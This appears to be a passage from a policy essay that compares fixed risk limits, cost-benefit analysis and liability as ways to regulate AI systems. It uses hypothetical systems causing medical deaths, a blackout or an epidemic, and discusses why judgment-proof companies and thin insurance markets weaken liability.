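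Defenders of fixed limits can reply that the cost-benefit calculation for P works only because its numbers are known. A company that wants to release R would estimate its risks and benefits, and could justify almost any decision by adjusting either estimate. Koessler and colleagues argue that deciding on an acceptable risk in advance prevents companies from concluding afterwards that whatever risk they found was acceptable. They also doubt that anyone can easily weigh scientific advances against harms such as discrimination or disinformation.

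Valuing every death at $10 million also gives a strange answer for R. Its 20 expected deaths are worth $200 million a year, so R passes if it brings $1 billion of benefits. But the epidemic would cost $200 trillion, more than the world produces in a year, and the survivors couldn't pay for it out of R's past profits. An analyst can add the cost of a broken society, but then the result depends mostly on that figure.

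The two approaches can be combined. Behrens and Özcan found that governments commonly set acceptable risk for the nuclear, food, drug and aviation industries by weighing a technology's advantages against its harms. A regulator can do this analysis once, publish a limit and revise it every few years, so that companies can't reopen the question whenever the limit becomes inconvenient. Below the limit, a rule like Britain's ALARP can still require cheap improvements such as Q's backup.

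### The case for liability

Liability avoids the need to choose a numerical limit. If a court made P's developer pay $10 million for every death, the developer would face a yearly bill of $400 million. It would pay $60 million for the automatic check because that would cut the bill by $250 million, but it wouldn't pay for the doctors' review. Cost-benefit analysis gives the same result, but liability doesn't require a regulator to know what either measure costs. Each death prevented would also lower the bill, so the developer would have a reason to improve P even when deaths were well below a cap. If the penalty for exceeding a cap is fixed, a developer over the cap has no more reason to avoid 600 deaths than 60.

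But if only one in five families could prove that P caused a death, the automatic check would save the developer $50 million in damages, less than it costs, so the developer wouldn't buy it. Koessler and colleagues note that causation alone isn't enough in tort law, the law of compensation for harm. A developer might escape liability, for example, because a user ignored a warning or another company had changed the model.

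S has the opposite problem because its developer would pay $3 billion a year for the 300 deaths and receive nothing from the people S saved, most of whom would never know. The developer could recover some of the benefit by charging more for cars that are cheaper to insure, but insurers aren't yet ready to price them. The National Association of Mutual Insurance Companies says its members need credible data on repair costs and on the frequency, severity and causes of losses before they can set different rates for automated miles (Washington, 2026, *IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments*).

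Liability fails most badly for large disasters, because a company can't pay more than it owns. If each death is valued at $10 million, Q's blackout would cause $20 billion of harm. If its operator is worth $5 billion, its expected payment is $5 million a year instead of $20 million, so it won't buy the $15 million backup. Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof. Even if R's developer were worth $1 trillion and the courts still worked after the epidemic, its expected payment would be only $1 million a year for a risk that costs society $200 million a year.

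Lawmakers could require Q's operator to buy insurance for the rest, which would give the insurer a reason to demand the backup. But specialist AI policies currently cover at most about $50 million per client, and Q's blackout would cost 400 times that. A government could insure larger losses itself and charge a premium based on the risk, but it would need to estimate the probability of disaster, just as it would to enforce a limit. For R, no payment could restore what the epidemic destroyed, so the premium would be useful only if it led the developer to make R safer or not to release it.
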